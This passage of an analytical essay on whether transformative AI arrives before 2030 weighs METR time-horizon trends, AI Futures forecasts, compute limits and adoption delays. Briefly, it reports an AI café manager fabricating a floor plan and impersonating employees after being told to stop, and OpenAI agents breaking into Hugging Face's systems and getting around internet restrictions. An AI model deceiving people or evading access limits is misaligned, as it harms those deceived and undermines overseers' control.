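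METR published newer results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. The horizon figure is secondhand, but it fits the earlier trend well. A horizon of 16 hours in March, doubling every four months, would reach about 39 hours by early September, when OpenAI released Astra. If it then doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it would reach nearly 90,000 hours by the end of 2029.

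### What the extrapolation leaves out

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work, because a person who failed at half of her assignments would soon lose her job. At 80%, the horizon is much shorter. tdko (2025), a commenter on LessWrong, noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If horizons grow equally fast at both success rates, as METR has found so far, models reach any given horizon at 80% about ten months later than at 50% when horizons double every four months, and about 17 months later when they double every seven.

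Nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, either. The AI Futures Project once guessed that AI could begin to seriously improve itself at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, set the requirement for fully automating coding at an 80% horizon of three years, and later lowered it to one year. The table shows when AI would reach three possible requirements, starting from 16 hours at the end of March 2026 for 50% success and 3 hours at the end of April 2026 for 80%.

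| Required horizon | 50% success, 4-month doubling | 50% success, 7-month doubling | 80% success, 4-month doubling | 80% success, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | May 2027 | March 2028 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year | July 2028 | April 2030 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three working years | February 2029 | March 2031 | December 2029 | September 2032 |

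Eight of the twelve dates fall before 2030, so a forecaster who found all twelve combinations equally likely would give AI a 67% chance of reaching the required horizon by then. But that horizon is measured on METR's tasks, and the strongest criticisms are that performance on those tasks may be a poor guide to performance on other work.

Measurement error in the horizons is a smaller problem. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At a four-month doubling time, that would move the dates by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

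Changing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). Over the 45 months to 2029, a 16-hour time horizon would grow to about 98,000 hours if it doubled every 109 days, and to about 690,000 hours, seven times as many, if it doubled every 89.

*How to game the METR plot* adds that the formula makes a steady trend more likely. Once METR assumes a curve of that shape, solving just one more task is enough to put a new model's horizon roughly on the exponential line. Few tasks in the old set were long, so a handful of results could determine the latest and most important points. METR conceded part of this in May, when it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks it added in November should help, but the human times for them are partly estimates, since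 it is hard to pay many people to spend weeks on the same problem.

A more basic objection is that hours may be the wrong unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Going from one hour to two might take a much bigger improvement than going from 1,000 hours to 2,000, or a much smaller one. If so, exponential growth in hours is little evidence of how fast AI is getting closer to doing everything people do.

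METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Models did much worse on the work in METR's November tests that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

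Naam argues that records of real work should replace such benchmarks. The best figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's agents therefore still fail most tasks that would take a person half a day, although METR's figure for Astra is a week.

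Naam is right that the gap is very large, but OpenAI's figures also show rapid growth. Fitting METR's kind of curve to those four percentages puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so it doubled roughly every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. If that rate continued, the horizon on real research would be about 450 hours at the end of 2029, which is less than three working months and still far below 39,000 hours. Four percentages from two dates are weak evidence of a trend, and researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

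### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project combines several of these ideas. Its model projects effective compute, estimates how capable AI will be at each level, and lets AI that helps with research speed up the growth of effective compute. It produces a timeline for each of three milestones:

- An *automated coder* is an AI that a leading company would keep even if the alternative were to keep all its human software engineers.
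- A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI that a company would prefer, working alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, so it could automate all white-collar work.

All three are capabilities, and the last is the closest to AGI.

At first, the model used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. By April 2026 it was mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project gave four reasons: METR's revised task set, results from new models, a shorter estimated doubling time (from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland), and Kokotajlo's decision to lower the required 80% horizon from three years to one.

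Under plain exponential growth, the last two reasons together would bring the date forward by more than the whole change in Kokotajlo's median. At the old doubling time of 5.5 months, lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings, which saves about nine months. Going from 3 hours to a working year then takes 9.4 doublings, and making each 1.5 months shorter saves another 14 months. The new doubling time came from data, but Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

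The model also allows *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. There is some evidence against the early version of this assumption. The superexponential curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, as tdko pointed out, but METR's figure was only three hours in April 2026.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged in August that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". They do not know what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they prefer, based on *coding uplift*, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They estimate how quickly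 the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles, then extend that trend until it reaches the level they expect from an automated coder. For example, when the extra speed doubles from 0.5 to 1, uplift rises from 1.5 to 2. These changes shortened their timelines only slightly.

Less than three months later, their timelines changed a great deal. From METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was already making the company's AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

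| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's *research taste*, or skill at choosing what to study | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
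| Keep only the model's runs that have a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All of the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give probabilities of 35% to 65% for a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, so their probabilities for the end of 2029 must be at least as high. These forecasts all assume that AI advances about as fast as is technically feasible, with no substantial deliberate slowdown. An unconditional forecast for 2030 would also have to account for the possibility of such a slowdown.

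The five methods agree fairly closely, but they are not independent. Several use figures from the same company or start from the same report, so an error in METR's estimate would affect many of the dates at once. That report was the main reason for the change, and METR's own range for the speed-up is wide. According to Mother Jones, Cotra, who now works at METR, agrees with critics that the debate needs much more and much better evidence.

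The February 2027 date also depends on a result that was very unlikely under the model. In August, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If METR is right, that speed-up has happened, which is a reason to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues instead kept the model and discarded the more than 96% of runs that did not fit. The remaining runs have the most extreme settings, which nothing else has tested. If METR's estimate is wrong and the true speed-up is only 1.3, for instance, the filter has also removed many of the runs that were closest to the truth. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later.

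They acknowledge most of this. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, warned that the modeling might contain errors, and called their search for what had gone wrong with the model highly preliminary. They also think errors are very unlikely to change the overall conclusion, since projections that leave out any further speed-up from automation still give dates in 2027 or 2028.

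Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and shares many of their assumptions, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test influential models of this kind as thoroughly as researchers test climate models. The groups would compare each model's predictions with events as they happen. The first clear test of the AI Futures model is months away, because its filtered version gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027.

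## What are the strongest reasons for and against arrival before 2030?

An extrapolation to 2030 is only as good as the reasons for expecting AI progress to continue. People mostly disagree about whether developers can keep increasing the computing power, money and staff behind AI, whether AI's skill at well-defined tasks will carry over to messy work, whether AI speeds up AI research enough for the gains to compound, and how soon society will change once a capable system exists. Companies and governments could also deliberately slow AI down, a possibility that the AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out.

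### Can the inputs keep growing?

Todd, in *The Case for AGI by 2030*, estimated in 2025 that the computation used for the largest training run was growing about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms made it go about three times further each year. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 12 a year. He expected both trends to continue until at least 2028, and perhaps until 2032, before they meet four limits:

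- *Money.* The largest training run of 2028 would cost about $10 billion. A run ten times larger would need hundreds of billions in investment, and the next tenfold increase would need trillions.
- *Electricity.* AI chips would use about 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40%.
- *Chips.* TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could produce five times as many of them, but 50 times as many would require a huge construction program.
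- *Researchers.* Discoveries get harder as people make the easy ones, so a steady pace requires ever more staff. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and the supply of talented people cannot support such growth for long.

Todd concludes that AGI will arrive either early or much later. He thinks the probability of arrival in a given year rises until about 2027 and then declines, perhaps to a tenth of its 2025 level by the mid-2030s.

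Suppose we know only that the effective compute AGI needs lies somewhere in the next 12 powers of ten, each equally likely. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it will rise by 3.2 powers of ten in three years, which gives a 27% chance of reaching AGI in that time. If computation and algorithms each improved by only 50% a year, it would rise by 1.1, and the chance would be 9%.

Limits on inputs explain why the yearly chance should fall after about 2030, but they do not show that it is high before then. Someone who thinks AGI is very far away can therefore accept everything Todd says about chips and electricity. The 27% in the calculation, for example, falls to less than 14% if the requirement could lie anywhere in the next 24 powers of ten.

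He also seems to overstate how sharply progress would slow. He says that if computation and algorithms improved by 50% a year, an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. That is roughly right if 50% is their combined growth rate. But if each grew by 50%, effective compute would grow by 125% a year, and the same advance would take about eight years.

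Toby Ord expects the slowdown to start sooner, and predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute. A slowdown that starts in 2027 rather than 2030 would affect nearly all of the time left before 2030.

Financial evidence from 2026 favors Todd. His main worry about money was that AI models would not earn enough to justify training runs above $10 billion, but revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin adds that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% in a year, so it was not growing by selling at a loss. He estimates that the industry is investing about $600 billion in 2026 and will need about the same amount in yearly revenue to earn a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic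 were on course for combined revenue of $200 billion a year by December, so investors are still betting on much more growth.

Chip supply has tightened. Computing power used to get about 30% cheaper each year, but the price of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. High prices attract investment, but they also show that companies cannot get all the chips they want. The number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. AI's total computing power has tripled annually partly because AI has taken over production capacity that used to serve phones, games and personal computers. Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge fraction of all chips and memory by 2030, which would leave little capacity to take from other products.

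Local opposition has also begun to stop data center construction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites reporting in *The Economist* that at least 20 American projects were canceled because of it in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. The $85 billion is about a seventh of what the industry is investing in 2026 alone, so the cancellations have probably not slowed AI much yet.

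The cost of running AI also looks like a weaker limit than it did. In January, Wiblin argued that more than half of the progress in 2025 may have come from letting models compute for longer on each question, which users must pay for every time. The AI safety group Redwood Research then analyzed METR's tasks and found that AI's cost had stayed at about 3% of a human's as the tasks got longer. This is one analysis of one set of tasks, but if it holds more widely, a company could spend 30 times as much on AI for an important problem and still pay no more than it would pay a person.

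Apart from Ord's slowdown, these limits mostly take effect around the end of 2029 or later, so they are a better reason to doubt that AGI will arrive in the early 2030s than that it will arrive before 2030.

### Does skill at tidy tasks carry over to messy work?

Todd also set out the best case he could find against his own view. Reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct answers, works badly for jobs in which success takes months to show and is hard to judge even then. AI could therefore become superhuman at well-defined tasks and remain poor at long, ill-defined ones, which make up much of most professional jobs. If programming takes half of a software engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, her total output rises by a factor of only

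1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8.

Some AI researchers think the problem is more fundamental than training data. Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argues that models trained to predict text cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world, sensory contact with it and the ability to plan. Gary Marcus doubts that deep learning, the large-neural-network approach behind all current leading models, can reach it at all. Yet LeCun's own dates are not very late. According to Sarma and colleagues, he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

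LeCun's best-known example turned out to be wrong. In 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Todd points out that within two months, GPT-3.5 could correctly answer a question about this. LeCun's theory could still be right, since a model that answers such questions may still be unable to plan a year's work.

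Andrej Karpathy's change of mind is more informative. In October 2025 he dismissed AI agents as "slop". Two months later, after trying new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Skeptics had said that useful agents would need some missing ingredient, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. As far as Wiblin could tell, developers had made no progress on any of these. More computation and reinforcement learning had made each step reliable enough for programmers to hand over whole projects. But Karpathy was praising AI at programming, where answers are easy to check. His praise is not a retraction of his estimate that AGI is about a decade away.

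Todd's first reply to the case against his view is that small gains in reliability can make a large difference. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it completes the task 82% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are random, in which case an agent could overcome them by trying again. But GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, which looks more like a lack of skill than bad luck.

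The second reply is that a long task consists of short ones, such as making a plan and carrying out its first step, so an AI that masters short tasks should soon manage long ones. But someone has to decide what the short tasks are, and current models seem to be worst at that. The company Andon Labs has put an AI system called Luna in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. Wiblin reports that Luna is fairly good at running the shop from day to day but gives almost no thought to long-term strategy.

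Wiblin collected this result and several others, as of July 2026:

| Test | What the AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Separate, well-specified tasks from 44 professions | Best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025; judges now prefer the human's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $1,000 at the end in mid-2025 and $10,000 now; a good human could make over $60,000 |
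| AI Village | Runs small real projects, such as fundraising | $2,000 raised for charity; 23 people at a live event |
| San Francisco shop | Manages the whole business | Bank balance down from $94,000 to $64,000 in three months |
| Stockholm café | Manages the whole business | Bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of office work with thousands of messy files | Best model completed everything in a task about 3% of the time |

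AI does better on tidier tasks. The GDPval result should count for less because people judged the original answers, while AI models judged the recent ones. The losses at the shop and the café should also count for less, since most new human-run cafés fail too, and nobody ran a comparable business with a human manager and the same starting cash. Still, the AI managers made some mistakes that few human managers would make. The AI in Stockholm invented a floor plan for its permit application and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol license. When told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

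Three years is long enough for this to change. If earnings on Vending-Bench 2 kept growing tenfold a year, they would pass the human figure in about nine months, though that trend rests on only two data points. There is no common scale for tidy and messy tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap between them is closing. It is also unclear how much training on tasks with checkable answers improves a model at everything else. Present methods might be enough by 2029 if it helps a lot, but if it helps little, AI could become superhuman at programming and still be unable to run a café. The possibility that it helps little is the best technical reason to doubt arrival before 2030, and the weak results for judgment in METR's November tests suggest that this reason still applies to newer models.

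### Does AI speed up AI research enough to compound?

An AI that could do AI research might not need to be good at running a café, because faster research might supply the missing abilities. According to Wiblin, Anthropic says that its staff now each ship eight times as much code as they did 18 months earlier, and that Claude's success rate on hard, open-ended programming tasks rose from 10% to 75% in nine months. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

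None of these figures measures research progress directly. Programming is only one part of research, and a company that has eight times as much code may not need most of it. OpenAI did not say how small the share was before it grew 100-fold. Anthropic also reported that, in cases where its researchers thought they had gone wrong, its model Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better research direction than theirs 64% of the time. Where they thought they had chosen well, it did so only 20% of the time. In both groups, AI judged which direction was better. Naam's point that OpenAI's agents still fail most half-day research tasks is a further reason for caution.

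The pace of new models is a more direct test. On Anthropic's index of capabilities, Mythos Preview brought six months of progress in three months. The company's staff then used it heavily in their research, but progress returned to the old rate over the next two months, though that is a short test. Wiblin thinks the jump came from the model's size, rumored to be about five times that of its predecessors, rather than from faster research.

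Cunningham and his co-authors, most of them economists, tried to calculate how strong the feedback has to be. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. They call the result a *self-sustaining acceleration* if progress keeps getting faster even when the company adds no more staff or computing power. This requires

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r*, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. The second number, *e*, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The third, *c*, measures how much the index rises as algorithms improve. The economists estimate it at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds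 about 4.5 points. When *r* is 1, progress will slow down unless each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. Those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the much newer Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the time did not clearly show that the older model made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching that threshold would have required a more than tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

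The result is easy to overturn. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate and is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. But the paper also lists a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which raises *r* to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. The gain per point is also probably rising. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

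Earlier work had reached more favorable conclusions. Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if AI automates AI research, the resulting feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson and three co-authors add an economic loop, in which better AI also earns money that pays for more research. AI companies' revenue shows that this loop is already running, but it works through data centers and chip factories, which take years to build.

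Computing power could also limit the feedback. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its products. A company that replaced all its researchers with AI would still have to wait for experiments to run. Wiblin thinks full automation might only double the pace of research, or might raise it 10- or 20-fold. The low end has some historical support. Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens of people to thousands without a radical speed-up. One AI researcher told Wiblin that some tasks that took him a year as a doctoral student a decade ago now take an afternoon, but that the tools responsible had only kept progress roughly constant over that decade.

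Cunningham and colleagues also describe *growth spurts*, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI makes one 100 times more efficient but cannot improve the other. The total computation falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes less than twice as efficient, and further work on the first process would save almost nothing. *Lossy self-improvement*, from the newsletter Interconnects, similarly argues that friction and repetition grow as companies apply more agents to a problem, and predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

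Even a lasting acceleration might be narrow. The feedback needs only the skills that improve algorithms, so AI could keep getting better at AI research while hardly improving at nursing, sales or management. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most skills take practice and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice most jobs. For many tasks the data do not exist, so a model that learns faster from data would not help. Cunningham and colleagues reply in part that a narrow system might discover how to build models that learn efficiently while people are using them. But such models would still have to be used in hospitals and offices to learn what people do there. On this view, widespread use has to come before general ability, which makes arrival before 2030 considerably less likely.

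Faster AI research can affect whether transformative AI arrives before 2030 even without a self-sustaining loop. If the whole industry sustained the doubling in speed that METR estimated for Anthropic in November, the three years before 2030 would contain six years of progress at the old rate. The low and high ends of METR's range would give about four and nine years.

### How long from capability to transformation?

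Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that capable AI would change the economy slowly. Sarma and colleagues list the reasons for this view: regulators have to approve new uses, factories have to build robots, companies have to reorganize their work before they gain much from a new tool, and workers and voters may resist.

Surveys of companies so far fit this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. But AI may already be reducing employment among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative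 to other workers, and their August 2026 update puts the gap at 19%. A Danish study found a similar decline, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

The answers from executives show what AI of the past few years has done in companies that were still learning to use it. They are weaker evidence about a system that could do most jobs, because such a system would need much less reorganization around it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, asked about that case directly. They surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about American economic growth, first overall and then under three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030:

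- In the *slow* scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the *moderate* scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the *rapid* scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and does so as cheaply and reliably as people work today.

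The average economist gave a 61.4% probability to the moderate and rapid scenarios together. Yet the median forecast for annual growth was 2.5% when all scenarios were weighted by their probability, compared with 2% in typical official and private forecasts. Under the rapid scenario, experts as a whole expected annual growth of about 4%, and economists expected 3.5%. Economists also expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline.

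Growth of 4% would be a large change, but not on the scale of the industrial revolution. Three years at that rate would make the economy about 12% larger, compared with 8% at 2.5%. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly over what very capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would exist. If the typical expert is right about those economic effects, transformation before 2030 would be unlikely even if AGI arrived before then.

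The experts' figure may be too low. Their explanations, such as adoption lags and the history of earlier technologies, are based on experience with machines that could not replace researchers and managers. Some economic models predict explosive growth if AI automates both production and research. After reviewing the arguments, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of such growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor, though that date is seven decades after 2030. Economists' answers also varied far more under the rapid scenario than without it, so a substantial minority may expect much more than the median of 3.5%.

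Todd argues that AI could transform society even if most sectors adopt it slowly. He expects most of the economy to continue much as before at first, with human doctors, plumbers and baristas, while AI advances quickly in software, parts of science and above all AI research, where the developers are also the users and don't need anyone's approval. Wider change could then follow suddenly. A single invention, such as nuclear weapons, can also change the world without first affecting productivity statistics. This is possible, but the whole sequence would have to happen within three years for transformative AI to arrive before 2030.

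A short calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose that a system able to do most cognitive work appears on 30 June 2028, which leaves 18 months before the deadline. If society always took exactly two years to change, transformation before 2030 would be impossible. More realistically, the delay is uncertain. If the chance that transformation begins is the same in every month after the system appears, and the median delay is *m* years, the probability that it begins within *w* years is

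1 − 2^(−*w*/*m*).

With a median delay of five years and 1.5 years left, this gives 19%. The system's arrival date is also uncertain, so the table includes a forecaster who gives it a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 15% in 2029. She assumes a mid-year arrival in each case, multiplies each year's probability by the chance that transformation follows before 2030, and adds the results.

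| Median delay | Transformation before 2030 if the system appears in mid-2028 | The same, for a forecaster who gives a 45% chance of the system before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 65% | 26% |
| 2 years | 41% | 16% |
| 5 years | 19% | 8% |
| 10 years | 10% | 4% |

Even with a median delay of one year, her probability of transformation is little more than half her probability of capability. The formula probably overstates the chance of transformation, because it makes transformation as likely in the first month as in any later one, although organizations need time to test a system and rebuild their work around it. But a forecaster who expects a system capable enough to speed up its own adoption should use a shorter delay.

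### Could a deliberate slowdown delay it?

Several AI companies paused some of their work in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its agents broke into the company Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, after which OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

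OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The pause covered all other training of the company's most capable models, and any testing or running of them with tools. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

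Many people in the industry want to be able to slow down together. Wiblin mentions a statement, signed by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies, that calls for an international effort to build the technical and political tools for managing the speed of AI development. Dario Amodei argued for a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed. Acting on such a call is much harder than signing it, because a company that pauses alone may lose its lead. The American government has shown little interest in requiring companies to slow down. According to the Associated Press, President Trump promised in late September never to "stifle" AI, and the safety accord that he and six technology companies signed that week is voluntary.

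The pauses of 2026 affected single companies, and most lasted weeks. In November, METR still found that AI development at Anthropic was running much faster than before. But a longer halt across the industry would greatly reduce the chance of meeting a deadline this close. The imaginary forecaster from the first section gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 15% chance by the end of 2029. If her timeline assumed no halt, a year-long halt in 2027 would delay her whole curve by a year and cut her probability for "before 2030" from 15% to 8%. A six-month halt would cut it to about 11.5%. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because companies could keep building data centers during a halt and catch up afterwards.

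If she gave a year-long halt only a 20% chance, her unconditional probability would fall no further than 13.6%.

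## When can a timeline estimate be built by multiplying stages?

A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of several stages if the event needs every stage, the stages together are enough to bring it about, and each probability assumes that all the earlier stages have happened. The simplest case is P(possible) × P(by *t* | possible). These conditions are harder to meet with more stages, and an estimate that breaks them is often too low. The best-known example for AI multiplies the probabilities of ten stages to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

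### The chain rule

For three events A, B and C, the chain rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The multiplication rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B | A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and P(C | A and B) is P(A and B and C) divided by P(A and B). Multiplying P(A), P(B | A) and P(C | A and B) cancels everything except P(A and B and C). The rule therefore holds for any events in any order, independent or not, as long as no condition has a probability of zero.

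Mistakes come from using P(C) where the rule has P(C | A and B). Suppose transformative AI needs three advances, each with a 50% chance of happening in time. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Now suppose that the world is either fast or slow, with equal probability. Each advance has a 90% chance in a fast world and a 10% chance in a slow one. Taken alone, each still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all three is

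0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

The correct factors are 50%, 82% and 89%. If the first advance happens, the world is probably fast (90%), so the second has a chance of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%. After two advances, the chance that the world is fast is 98.8%, so the third has an 89% chance. The error grows with the number of stages. For ten such advances, the probability that all ten happen is 17%, but multiplying 50% ten times gives 0.1%.

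### Ten stages to 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate on transistors. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to mean $25 an hour and required such AI to be in large-scale use before 2043.

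| Stage | Probability, given the earlier stages | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | AI still struggled with driving, walking and radiology |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | People take decades to learn many jobs by practice |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | A brain's computation would cost far more |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | The world might need 40 million new robots a year |
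| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | Factories and power plants take years to build |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Fear for jobs and national security |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Early AGI might advise people to stop |
| No derailment by war | 70% | China might invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | Engineered viruses become easier to make |
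| No derailment by depression | 95% | Investment would fall |

The first five factors multiply to 1.1% and the last five to 38%, so all ten multiply to 0.4%. By this reasoning, the probability before 2030 must be even lower.

The stage about running costs has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Matching that on Nvidia's best chips in 2023 would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, and costs would have to fall about 100,000-fold. They expect better chips to cut costs 10- to 100-fold, so the rest of the reduction would have to come from AI that needs much less computation than a brain. They have little idea how much it will need, so they give equal probability to ten ranges, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computation or less to 100,000 times a brain's or more.

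The 16% therefore depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors used the same comparison, put the brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Lowering all ten ranges by five powers of ten to match her figure, while keeping the chip forecasts the same, raises the 16% to about 66% and the final answer from 0.4% to 1.6%.

The case for the higher figure is that real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. In one experiment, researchers needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single real one. But imitating everything a neuron does may take far more computation than reproducing the useful part of what it does. One critic pointed out that, if the higher figure were right, matching human vision should take millions of times more computation than anyone has used, yet AI already matches people on many visual tasks.

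### Do the stages meet the conditions?

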